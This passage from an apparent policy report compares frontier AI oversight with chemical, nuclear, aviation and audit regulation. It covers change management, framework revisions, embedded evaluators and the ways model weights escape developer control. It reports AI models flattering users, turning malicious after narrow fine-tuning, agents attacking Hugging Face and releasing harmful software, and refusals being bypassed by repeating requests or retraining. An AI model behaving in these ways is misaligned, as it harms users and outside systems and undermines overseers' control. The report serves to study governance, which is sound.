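| EU Code of Practice framework | At least yearly; reports on the most capable models every 6 months, with exceptions | Reason to think that the framework no longer works |

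The Seveso interval comes from the European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012). The nuclear interval comes from the IAEA's *Periodic Safety Review for Nuclear Power Plants* (2013), which is guidance rather than law. Food manufacturers usually repeat the analysis every year, even where the rules allow three years, according to Food Safety Magazine's *Reanalysis*.

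On paper, AI developers review their plans at least as often as anyone else. But Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and at least ten more models by the end of November: Opus 4.7 and 4.8; Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June; Opus 5 in July; Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 in September; and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. With annual reviews, all eleven releases could fall between one review and the next.

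The length of the software tasks that models can complete gives a rough idea of how much models change between reviews of a plan. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute both estimated in 2026 that this length doubles about every four months. At that pace, it grows eightfold in a year and about 33,000-fold (15 doublings) over a five-year review cycle. If models could complete an hour's work at one review, they would be able to complete 16 years of full-time work at the next.

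This trend may not hold, and a model that handles tasks eight times as long is not eight times as dangerous. Between 2019 and 2025, the length of tasks that models could handle doubled about every seven months, a rate that would give about 380-fold growth in five years. Even at that slower pace, task length more than triples in a year, so an annual review can't be the main way of catching new dangers.

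### What a factory does between reviews

Five years between reviews would be too long for the bleach factory too if nobody looked at its hazards in the meantime. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* also requires management of change for each modification, and the five-year review checks that the hazard analysis still matches the plant.

Suppose the factory wants to feed chlorine into the caustic soda 20 per cent faster, which is outside the range in its operating procedures. It would go through these steps:

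1. An engineer writes down the technical basis for the change, including why the pipes and tank can handle the higher flow.
2. The firm assesses the effect on safety. The faster reaction gives off more heat, and the scrubber on the vent may be too small for the gas that would escape if the caustic soda ran out.
3. It revises the operating procedures, for example by giving the operator less time to close the chlorine valve.
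4. It decides how long the change will last. If this is a two-week trial, the old rate returns on a set date.
5. Whoever has the authority under the firm's written procedure approves the change.
6. The firm trains the operators and updates its drawings and safe limits.

If the change alters the recorded safety information, the firm also carries out a pre-startup safety review. Before any chlorine enters the modified equipment, the firm confirms that the equipment matches the design, the procedures are adequate, the steps above are complete and everyone involved has been trained.

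The rule does not require an assessment for a "replacement in kind", meaning a part that satisfies the original design specification, such as a new hose in the right alloy. OSHA's guidance counts revisions to computer programs as changes. It suggests a checklist and one authorised reviewer for minor, well-understood changes, and a hazard evaluation with approval from the operations, maintenance and safety departments for complex ones.

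Temporary changes get the same treatment because they have caused disasters. In 1974 the owners of a chemical works at Flixborough in England removed a cracked reactor from a row of six and connected the reactors on either side with a makeshift pipe. The only drawing was a chalk sketch on the workshop floor. About two months later the pipe gave way, and the resulting explosion killed 28 people.

OSHA leaves all of this to the firm, but other regimes involve the authorities. A Seveso operator must notify the authorities of a significant modification in advance. Under *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, a British operator that wants to make a material change to its safety case normally has to submit the revision three months ahead, and the revision has no effect until the regulator accepts it. The operator first decides whether a change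 is material, though the regulator may challenge that decision. *Material change to a safety case* (2011), guidance from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, tells the operator to ask whether the change is likely to alter the basis on which the regulator accepted the case. New technology can alter that basis, as can a new owner with a different management system.

Three months is longer than the gap between most of Anthropic's launches in 2026. If the offshore rule applied to every new model, it would therefore work much like the waiting periods Amodei proposes for using new models in AI research.

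### Changes approved in advance

The FDA also regulates medical devices, and it has a faster way to handle updates to those that contain AI. Manufacturers retrain this software as they collect more data, and submitting a new application for each significant update would be slow. In December 2022, Congress confirmed that the FDA could approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. In its December 2024 guidance, the FDA asks for three things in the plan.

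A manufacturer of software that detects bleeding in brain scans, for example, can ask the FDA to approve planned updates in advance. The plan first describes the expected changes, such as retraining the software to read images from another brand of scanner. A protocol then sets out the data the manufacturer will use, how it will retrain and test the software, and what result the new version must achieve. The new version might have to find at least as many bleeds as the old one on scans that were not used in training. The third part assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can release the update without a new application, provided that it follows the protocol and the update passes the tests. Using the software to look for tumours would be outside the plan and would require a new application.

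This works because the device performs one task and radiologists can determine whether a scan showed a bleed. A frontier model has no fixed list of tasks, and its developer could hardly describe the next model's abilities in advance.

A developer could still write such a plan for routine updates to a model already on sale. The plan would state, before anyone knows the results, which tests an update must pass and what score counts as a failure. This would make it harder for a developer under commercial pressure to decide that a disappointing result was good enough.

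### Management of change for a model

No AI law contains a detailed duty of this kind, but the chemical version translates fairly well. Suppose a developer has had a model on sale for a month and its staff propose five changes. It might handle them as follows:

| Proposal | Does it count as a change? | Who signs | What the developer tests again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the same weights on new servers | No, if the outputs match | The engineer in charge | A sample of old and new outputs |
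| Train the model to refuse fewer harmless chemistry questions | Yes | Heads of product and safety | Refusals in every risk domain, with and without the filters |
| Let the same model reason for longer, or give it a new tool | Yes | Heads of product and safety | Dangerous abilities, under the new settings |
| Loosen the biology filter for vetted laboratories | Yes, with an end date if it is a trial | Head of safety and a senior manager outside sales | Attempts to get past the filter and the account checks |
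| Give the company's own agents access to its training systems | Yes | Heads of security and safety | Containment, monitoring and the means of stopping every agent |

Replacement in kind is the hardest idea to apply to AI models. A new hose qualifies because its specification lists everything that matters about it, but nobody can write such a specification for a model. Two versions with the same benchmark scores may behave differently on questions the benchmarks don't cover, so any further training has to count as a change.

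Training a model on a narrow task can change its behavior on unrelated ones. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The retrained model gave malicious answers to about a fifth of a set of unrelated questions, for instance recommending that AI should enslave humans, while the original model almost never did. The researchers deliberately chose bad training data, so ordinary updates are probably much safer. But a developer that retested only the model's coding would have missed these answers.

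In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o flatter its users and agree with them too readily. The company withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI, the automated tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good, though some of its expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went ahead with the release. Afterwards it said that it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch. A management-of-change procedure might have helped, since someone would have had to write down what the new training was likely to affect. But that person might equally have written that no safety effects were expected.

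Periodic reviews would still matter, because small changes add up. If a developer accepts any update that lowers the refusal rate by no more than one percentage point, ten updates could take the rate from 92 per cent to 82. The developer should therefore compare each version with a fixed baseline as well as with the previous version.

The main objection to reviewing every change is the time it takes. A plant may make a few changes a week, while a large AI company may alter its filters, instructions and models every day. Staff who have to approve everything soon approve without reading. Automated tests can check many small changes overnight, but specialists may need weeks to find out whether they can extract dangerous instructions from a model. A developer could reserve the specialists for changes that add abilities or loosen safeguards, and accept the risk of misjudging which changes those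 are.

California's law does part of this. A developer must publish a transparency report for a "substantially modified" model as well as for a new one, but the developer decides what "substantially" means and explains its method in its framework. British oil operators also decide first whether a change is material, but HSE can overrule them, and California gives no agency that power. The transparency report also comes out when the model does, which is too late to prevent a bad change.

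### When the company rewrites the plan

A bleach factory can rewrite its procedures, but it must still investigate accidents and follow accepted engineering codes, because OSHA's rule requires both. An AI developer can rewrite much more of its plan, because it mostly sets its own thresholds, safeguards and promises to stop.

Anthropic made the biggest such change in February 2026, when it replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with a new version. The old policy had promised to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that Anthropic would now pause only if it also had a significant lead over its competitors. If one company pauses alone, a less careful rival may take the lead, in which case the public gains nothing from the pause. But the condition makes the promise weakest in a close race, when a developer has the strongest reason to cut corners.

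In the new version, Anthropic also committed to publishing a roadmap for its safety work and, every three to six months, a report on the risks from its models. Outsiders may learn more from these reports than they did from a pledge the company had never had to carry out.

California's law had been in force for almost two months, but it probably had little bearing on the pledge. Anthropic had published a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with the law, and described the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. A developer can thus keep its most ambitious promises out of the document that the state can enforce. Even if the pledge had been in the statutory framework, the company could have dropped it. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), a developer that makes a "material modification" has 30 days to publish the new text with a justification, and the law does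 not define the term.

After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite its Preparedness Framework. The Seveso Directive similarly requires a chemical firm to review its safety report after a major accident and send any updated parts to the authorities "without delay". OpenAI tightened its controls quickly, but the April 2025 version of the framework still applied in late October. That version lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

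Developers have good reason to revise their frameworks often. A framework from 2023 would be nearly useless for the agents of 2026, and a law that made every revision difficult would encourage companies to promise as little as possible. But developers can loosen a commitment as easily as they can tighten one. A legislature could let them tighten their frameworks at once but require notice, perhaps 60 days, before they loosen anything. Officials, employees and journalists could then object while the old commitment still applied. ARI's rule that the safety margin can only rise is stricter, but it requires a way to measure the margin. A notice period requires only that someone decide which changes count as loosening. Companies would dispute some of those decisions, but not that dropping a pledge to pause counts.

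From January 2027, the California Department of Technology must recommend updates to the statute itself every year, according to the National Law Review. Its first recommendations could include a definition of "material modification".

### Regulating the company instead of the model

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that if models change too quickly for the law to follow, the law could instead apply to the company that makes them.

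A new model is hard to define because developers make models by fine-tuning old ones, combining them or connecting them to other software. A rule that required disclosure after every small adjustment would be unworkable. A looser definition may miss the adjustment that matters, because nobody knows for sure which technical features create the danger. Measuring the computation used to train a model raises similar questions, such as whether to include failed runs or the computation spent on generating training data with another model.

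Some dangers don't come from any single model. A developer might let a foreign government steal an important training method, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. It might have a very capable agent with no knowledge of pathogens and a weaker model with that knowledge. The two might be unsafe together even if each is fairly safe alone.

Drugs and banks illustrate the choice between regulating products and regulating companies. American law regulates drugs one by one, and a pill that has left the factory does not normally become more dangerous because of what the manufacturer does later. A bank's failure can suddenly make a safe account risky, which is why much of financial regulation applies to the institution. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a frontier developer is more like a bank, because its products depend on continuous monitoring and a flaw in one system can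 spread to the others.

The law they sketch would cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. At regular intervals, the company would disclose any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in any of its models, including unreleased ones, and the tests it had used. Between those reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to add substantial abilities or risk. Applying the law would not require determining whether the decision had produced a new model.

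California, New York and Illinois have adopted about half of this. Mayer Brown (2025), another law firm, notes that California's framework "applies to the organization". California's law also requires developers to summarize the risks of internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set. But the law still depends partly on the size of a training run, and each new model needs its own report. Ball and Ramakrishnan call a mixture like this a sensible intermediate step.

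Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach removes the legal argument about what a new model is, and quarterly reports would keep up with the technology much better than annual ones. On the four-month trend, task length grows by about 70 per cent in a quarter. But a developer would still have to decide which changes deserve attention and recognise a "major decision" when it made one. GPT-4o's flattering update would probably not have looked like one beforehand. They accept that such judgements stay hard, and reply that the difficulty then comes from the risks themselves and not from a badly chosen legal category.

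Disclosure also happens after the company has found something or made a decision, while management of change requires it to assess a change before making it. The two would be compatible, since a law could apply to the company as a whole and require it to run a management-of-change procedure for all its models, tools and internal agents. OSHA's rule contains a precedent for the pair of models that are dangerous only in combination, because it treats interconnected vessels as a single process, which the firm has to analyse as a whole.

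Ball and Ramakrishnan consider two objections to a law aimed at the biggest spenders. The first is that a company might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay under the limit. They reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that with so few firms at the frontier the trick would be obvious. The second objection, which troubles them more, is that the law would miss smaller companies if dangerous abilities spread to many of them. They say they have no very good answer to this, and suggest heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure from the misuse of powerful models.

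## A few firms that also produce the hazard science

Regulation is difficult now because a handful of developers build the frontier models and also hold most of the knowledge about their dangers. Regulators may one day have the opposite problem, if dangerous abilities spread to many smaller companies.

### Who knows about chlorine

The bleach factory's engineers know its pipes best, but thousands of people outside the company know about chlorine. University toxicologists study what it does to the lungs. The Chlorine Institute, a trade association, publishes guidance on hoses and valves. In 1985, a year after a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, the American Institute of Chemical Engineers set up a centre for process safety. Competing companies fund the centre and help write its guidebooks.

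Insurers have their own knowledge of hazards. Hartford Steam Boiler has insured boilers since 1866 and sends inspectors to examine them. An inspector who sees hundreds of boilers can recognise a fault that an owner of two has never seen, and the insurer can refuse cover until the owner fixes it.

Having so many similar sites also helps. The Chemical Safety Board investigated the Festus leak and found that the right and wrong alloys for a chlorine hose look the same. It asked the Chlorine Institute and the hose trade to find a reliable way to tell them apart, so that other plants could learn from the mistake.

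Safety engineers can also move between refineries, consultancies and inspectorates, and OSHA can hire inspectors whose next jobs do not depend on the firms they inspect. A factory could lie to them about its maintenance, but they would already know the hazards of chlorine.

### Who knows about frontier models

Academics usually can't build their own frontier models to study. Stanford's Marlowe research cluster started with 248 Nvidia H100 chips, while xAI's data centre in Memphis had about 100,000 in 2024. Outsiders can study released models, and they have done some of the best hazard research. Betley and his colleagues, for example, didn't work for OpenAI but used its paid service to find that training a model on insecure code can make it malicious on unrelated tasks. But outsiders cannot study an unreleased model, its training or the logs of a company's agents unless the company agrees.

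For its November 2026 report on Anthropic, METR worked with internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed staff, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. He points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that, apart from one jump, progress had not sped up. The acceleration became clear only with scores from internal models. METR also concluded that the risk report Anthropic had published in August "overall understates" the acceleration.

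Anthropic invited METR in but decided what it could publish, and redacted the details of what was driving the speed-up. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder whose reply appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details would help other companies go faster and so increase the danger. He may be right. Chemical regulators seldom have this problem, because a report on a near-leak of chlorine at one plant does not make leaks at other plants more likely.

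METR thinks that AI itself probably accounts for most of the speed-up. The developers' models are therefore doing a growing share of the research, and outsiders increasingly need AI to follow it. METR and Redwood Research had so much material to read after the Hugging Face attack that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes their admission that the agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

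### Few people and little money

The credits of the Carnegie report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues suggest how small the field is. Six of the 18 people listed as writers or advisers have since changed employer, two of them to AI companies. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the three academic leaders who advised Newsom, is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who had proposed competing private certifiers, is now at OpenAI. Two others joined Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation that funds AI safety research. One joined the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and one is now at California's Office of Emergency Services. Would-be auditors come from the same pool. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that Miles Brundage, who launched the auditing institute AVERI in January 2026, used to lead policy research at OpenAI.

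None of this is improper, and auditors and state offices need people who know how AI companies work. But an official may hope for a job at a company she regulates, and an auditor may still have friends at a company she audits, or own shares in it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends cooling-off periods for people moving between the industry and its auditors in either direction. Because the field is so small, a long cooling-off period could leave auditors with hardly anyone to hire.

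CAISI, the main federal body with this expertise, has a budget of $15 million, according to Sexton. The NRC has recently had about $940 million a year, more than 60 times as much, and the FAA's safety arm has had about $1.7 billion, though both have far more to inspect. Sexton wants at least $100 million for CAISI, or about $17 million for each of half a dozen developers. The NRC's whole budget, including its work on nuclear waste and medical radiation, comes to about $10 million per reactor. Congress could therefore supervise AI companies closely for a modest sum, and could recover it from them through fees, as the NRC does for most of its costs.

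The companies will still be able to spend much more. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture, a consultancy, each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic's share would average at least $200 million a year, 13 times CAISI's budget.

### When the promoter ran the laboratories

Safety research was similarly concentrated in the early years of nuclear power, but inside the government. The Atomic Energy Commission, which had to promote reactors as well as regulate them, also owned the laboratories that studied their safety. In 1970 and 1971 its Idaho laboratory ran small-scale tests of the emergency system that floods a reactor core after a pipe breaks. Most of the water escaped through the break without reaching the simulated core.

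The AEC issued interim rules for these systems and opened public hearings on them in January 1972. Critics of nuclear power cross-examined witnesses for more than a year, and several scientists from the AEC's own laboratories testified that they doubted its calculations. The AEC had been moving money from safety research on ordinary reactors to the breeder reactor it wanted to build. Alvin Weinberg, who directed its Oak Ridge laboratory and kept raising safety concerns, was forced out in 1973.

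In 1974 Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission. It gave the regulatory work and a research office to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the promotional work to another agency. When researchers later tested a loss of cooling in a small working reactor, the fuel stayed cooler than calculations had predicted, so the independent research benefited the industry too.

The doubts about emergency cooling came out before the AEC's promotional and regulatory work was separated, because critics could question the agency's scientists in public. There has been no comparable hearing at which critics could question AI developers' scientists. The usual lesson drawn from the AEC is to separate promotion from regulation. CAISI falls short of that to some extent, since it belongs to the Commerce Department, whose job is to promote American business.

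### Boeing's employees and the FAA's work

The FAA has never had enough specialists to check every part of an airliner, so for decades it has let some of the manufacturers' engineers do it on the agency's behalf. These engineers once reported directly to the FAA, but under an arrangement Boeing adopted in 2009, they reported to Boeing's managers. During the certification of the 737 MAX, roughly 45 FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees in this role.

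Late in development, Boeing changed the flight-control function involved in both crashes so that it could move the tail's horizontal stabiliser about four times as far each time it activated. The FAA engineers responsible for certification were still relying on a description of the weaker version. In a 2016 Boeing survey, about four in ten of the Boeing employees who did work on the FAA's behalf and replied reported undue pressure.

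The FAA had delegated this kind of work on earlier, very safe airliners, so delegation alone can't explain the crashes. The agency also had too few people who knew the aircraft well enough to decide which questions it should handle itself. In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve each company employee who does this work and allowed it to fine companies that interfere with them. Oversight of AI is looser still, because developers' employees do nearly all the checking and there is no government certification work for an agency to take back.

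### Hostages of each other

A small industry also has advantages. A regulator with six companies to watch can know each of them well, and the six chief executives can easily meet. Nuclear power is the best example of a small industry whose companies police one another.

After Three Mile Island, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). About every two years, a team of INPO staff and engineers on loan from other utilities spends about two weeks at a plant, watching people work. INPO then rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5. The public doesn't see the ratings, but the utilities' chief executives have learned one another's ratings at an annual meeting, and nobody wants to be last. The industry's mutual insurer requires plants to belong to INPO and considers the ratings when setting premiums.

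The political scientist Joseph Rees's 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other* describes how this worked. The title refers to the utilities' belief that another serious accident anywhere would turn the public against all of them, so each had a stake in how the worst plant was run. But INPO could not fine or close a plant, and peer pressure had limits. In Rees's account, INPO warned the utility that ran Peach Bottom, the plant with the sleeping operators, for years with little effect. After the NRC closed the plant, INPO's president bluntly criticised the company's management to its board, and the two top executives soon left.

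Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to about one in the early 1990s. The NRC was also tightening its rules, so the drop cannot all be attributed to INPO. Peer reviewers can miss the same problems that regulators miss. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining, and neither INPO nor the NRC had caught it.

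In INPO's early years most utilities were regional monopolies, so they could share safety lessons without helping a competitor. From the late 1990s many reactors passed to companies that compete to sell electricity. The economist Catherine Hausman found in 2014 that their safety had not deteriorated, so peer review may still work among companies that compete on price. But AI developers compete on technology, and a reviewer who understands how a rival trains its models has learned the rival's most valuable secrets.

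### Would AI companies police each other?

David Victor, a professor of public policy who sits on INPO's advisory board, proposed an AI version of INPO in the Los Angeles Times in September 2026. Utilities lend rivals their best engineers. Victor expects AI firms won't, but he thinks enough engineers worry about AI's dangers to staff a separate body. A few big firms that operate in the United States and together control most of the frontier market could start it. He described the evaluators that Amodei wanted inside AI companies as similar to INPO but "lacking needed independence".

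Victor said in a radio interview, KPBS's *What can nuclear power's past tell us about AI safety?*, that nearly all successful self-regulation happened because governments were ready to step in, and that Washington was signalling the opposite. He also distinguished the risk of inventing something dangerous from the risk of operating it badly, and said that nuclear experience mostly concerns operation. INPO could judge how well a crew ran a familiar type of reactor, but nobody could have done so for a type that changed every few months.

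Akhil Bhardwaj, in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, also calls the AI firms hostages of one another, but he partly describes a race, in which others may feel compelled to follow a company that pushes ahead recklessly. A utility had a reason to stop a neighbour from cutting corners, but an AI developer also has a reason to copy a rival that does.

In August 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tried a limited form of peer review, publishing tests of each other's released models. Some safeguards external to the models were relaxed for the tests. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* reports that Anthropic found "concerning behavior" in two OpenAI models, mostly involving misuse. The companies tested only models, whereas INPO's teams study how a company works.

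### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei's September 2026 essay proposed embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside an AI company. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI's would have "employee-like access". Nuclear inspectors have had something close to this for decades. Federal rules require a plant to give the NRC's resident inspectors free office space and immediate access "equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". The rules also forbid the plant from warning staff that an inspector has arrived. The NRC rotates resident inspectors after some years so that they don't grow too close to one plant.

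Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main reason for embedding evaluators. Outsiders used to test the final version of a model shortly before release, but the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants to do this work and so has an interest in the argument, but the facts of the attack support its conclusion.

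The terms vary a great deal, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

| Evaluator and company | What the evaluator can study | Limits on what it can publish |
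|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Most internal systems, with six staff; not customer data, privileged legal material or model architecture | Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological chapter of one risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
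| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert control, with six staff for four months | As for METR; what employees say needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own alignment tests, for six weeks | As for METR; nothing about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

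METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes close to what Amodei promised. OpenAI's arrangements fall well short of Altman's promise, and Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complains in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. A larger gap, according to thezvi, is that none of the four engagements checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Following them is the main thing California's law requires of OpenAI.

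Staff must also feel able to talk to outside evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. One of the men described fear among OpenAI's staff, an account the company disputed. Federal law protects nuclear workers who take a safety concern to the NRC. California protects AI employees who report certain dangers to the authorities or inside the company, but that protection does not clearly cover a conversation with a private evaluator.

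Evaluators who need an invitation, which NRC inspectors do not, may soften their findings even if nobody asks them to. METR and Redwood stood by their conclusions about the Hugging Face attack. But according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, they acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents had influenced their judgement calls in writing and redacting the report.

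Reuters also reports that the companies, afraid of leaks, have discussed barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. Evaluators would then lack INPO's greatest strength, its teams' experience of many plants. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* shows that comparison across developers is possible, since Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models for it.

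### Who pays the checker

METR is funded by donations and takes no fees from developers, though it accepts free use of their models. Transluce is taking no payment for its work at OpenAI. Few other evaluators could work unpaid on a large scale. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the two already run a joint business group. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 researchers and others, would rule out this arrangement because it asks that evaluators have no other significant business with the company. Goodfire's position is awkward for a different reason. thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion, though Goodfire turned the idea down.

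The FRONTIER Act and California's plans would make checks by independent verification organisations a legal duty, so a developer could no longer end them at will. Sexton sees a further advantage in private bodies, which a White House might find harder to pressure. But he warns that they could become rubber stamps, because the companies they check would pay them.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how much the method of paying auditors matters. Factories there hired and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. Between 2009 and 2011, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly divided 473 plants into two groups and kept the old system for one. For the other, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other technicians repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant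 met the standard, and the plants they audited then polluted less.

The trial is good evidence for California's idea of assigning verifiers to developers, but the researchers changed several things at once, and the repeat measurements may explain much of the effect. Repeating a measurement is a weaker check on an AI evaluation than on a chimney sample, because a second evaluator may get a different result even if the first was honest. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that results vary more as evaluators move from single models to groups of agents.

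Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors". Their model is the board that Congress created in 2002 to oversee the auditors of listed companies, after Arthur Andersen had approved Enron's accounts while earning more from Enron for consulting than for auditing. The law also banned auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. An equivalent rule for AI would exclude Accenture from auditing for now.

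### What competitors may agree on

American competition law limits how far companies can police one another. Sharing a warning about a hazard is rarely a problem, but agreeing to delay products is much riskier because it looks like what a cartel does. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court did not accept safety as a justification.

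Joint safety work can also hide collusion. The big American carmakers had agreed to cooperate on pollution controls, and in 1969 the Justice Department accused them of using the agreement to hold back the equipment. They settled without admitting it. AI companies that shared safety research could likewise quietly agree that none would adopt an expensive safeguard first.

Standards can hurt smaller rivals too. In the early 1970s an officer of a leading maker of boiler safety devices also sat on an engineering society's boiler code subcommittee. He and others arranged an official letter suggesting that a newcomer's device was unsafe, and his company's salesmen showed it to customers. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the society liable. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning would be similarly tempted to suggest that a smaller developer's models were unsafe whenever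 that developer trained them in an unusual way.

The companies could ask the Justice Department for its view before signing an agreement, or Congress could exempt safety cooperation under government supervision from antitrust law. Amodei's proposed waiting periods before a new model helps build its successor would carry the least antitrust risk if a statute required them, because the companies would be following the law rather than an agreement among themselves.

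## Hazards that leave the developer's control

A waiting period binds the company that built a model, but not others who have a copy. The bleach factory's plan assumes that the chlorine stays where someone can shut a valve. Even in Festus, where most of the emergency valves failed, a crew eventually closed the rail car's valves by hand and the gas dispersed. A frontier model can get out of its developer's reach in four ways: the developer publishes the weights, a thief steals them, a rival trains another model on the model's outputs, or the model acts as an agent on other people's systems.

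### What still works afterwards

According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer monitor its use, control access to it or withdraw it, and this loss is permanent. The published model keeps its training to refuse harmful requests, but users can often undo that with further training. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused hacking tasks but complied when AISI repeated the request a few times.

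Removing dangerous material from the training data is a more durable safeguard. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered texts relevant to biological weapons out of a small model's training data, and the model resisted 10,000 steps of later training meant to restore the knowledge. It could still use such information if someone supplied it in the prompt. The method works better for biology, where part of the danger lies in particular facts, than for hacking, which relies on programming skills that honest customers want.

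Someone who steals a model's weights has a full copy of the model and may keep the theft secret, so the developer may not know it happened. Weights can also leak publicly. In early 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights on a public forum. Developers can slow a theft by limiting how fast data leaves their systems. At one megabyte per second, copying a one-terabyte model would take almost 12 days, which gives security staff time to notice.

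California requires companies to report a theft of model weights only once someone is hurt, so a company whose most dangerous model is stolen might not have to report it to the state. The EU Code of Practice gives signatories five days to report a serious security breach, including the theft of weights.

A rival can imitate a model without its weights by asking it many questions and training its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that distillation is widely assumed to be the source of much Chinese AI progress, though several of the leading Chinese companies deny it. The rival decides which safeguards its own model has, but the original developer's filters still help because the rival can't train on answers the original model never gave.

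A joint British and American test of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, may show this effect. CAISI gave it 32 per cent on ExploitBench. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent and suggests distillation as a possible reason for the gap. A shortage of advanced chips could also explain it.

When agents attack outside systems, the developer still holds the weights and can stop every copy of the model once it notices the attack. But it cannot undo what the agents have already done, such as releasing harmful software, as one of Anthropic's models did.

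| Route | Controls that still work afterwards | Controls that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Published weights | Gaps in the model's knowledge, if the developer filtered the training data | Monitoring, filters, bans and withdrawal; refusal training, if a user wants to remove it |
| Stolen weights | Filters and account checks on the developer's own service; warnings to likely targets | Everything except filtered training data, on the thief's copy |
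| Imitation | Blocking the rival's accounts; refusing to give further dangerous answers | Any control over the rival's model |
| Agents on outside systems | Shutdown, cancelled passwords, activity logs | Containment; the developer cannot repair other people's systems from its own |

### How much time the safeguards buy

Even if nothing escapes a developer's control, its safeguards limit public access to a dangerous ability only until somebody publishes the weights of an equally capable model. Researchers estimate this delay by comparing an open-weight model's release date with that of the first closed model that scored as well.

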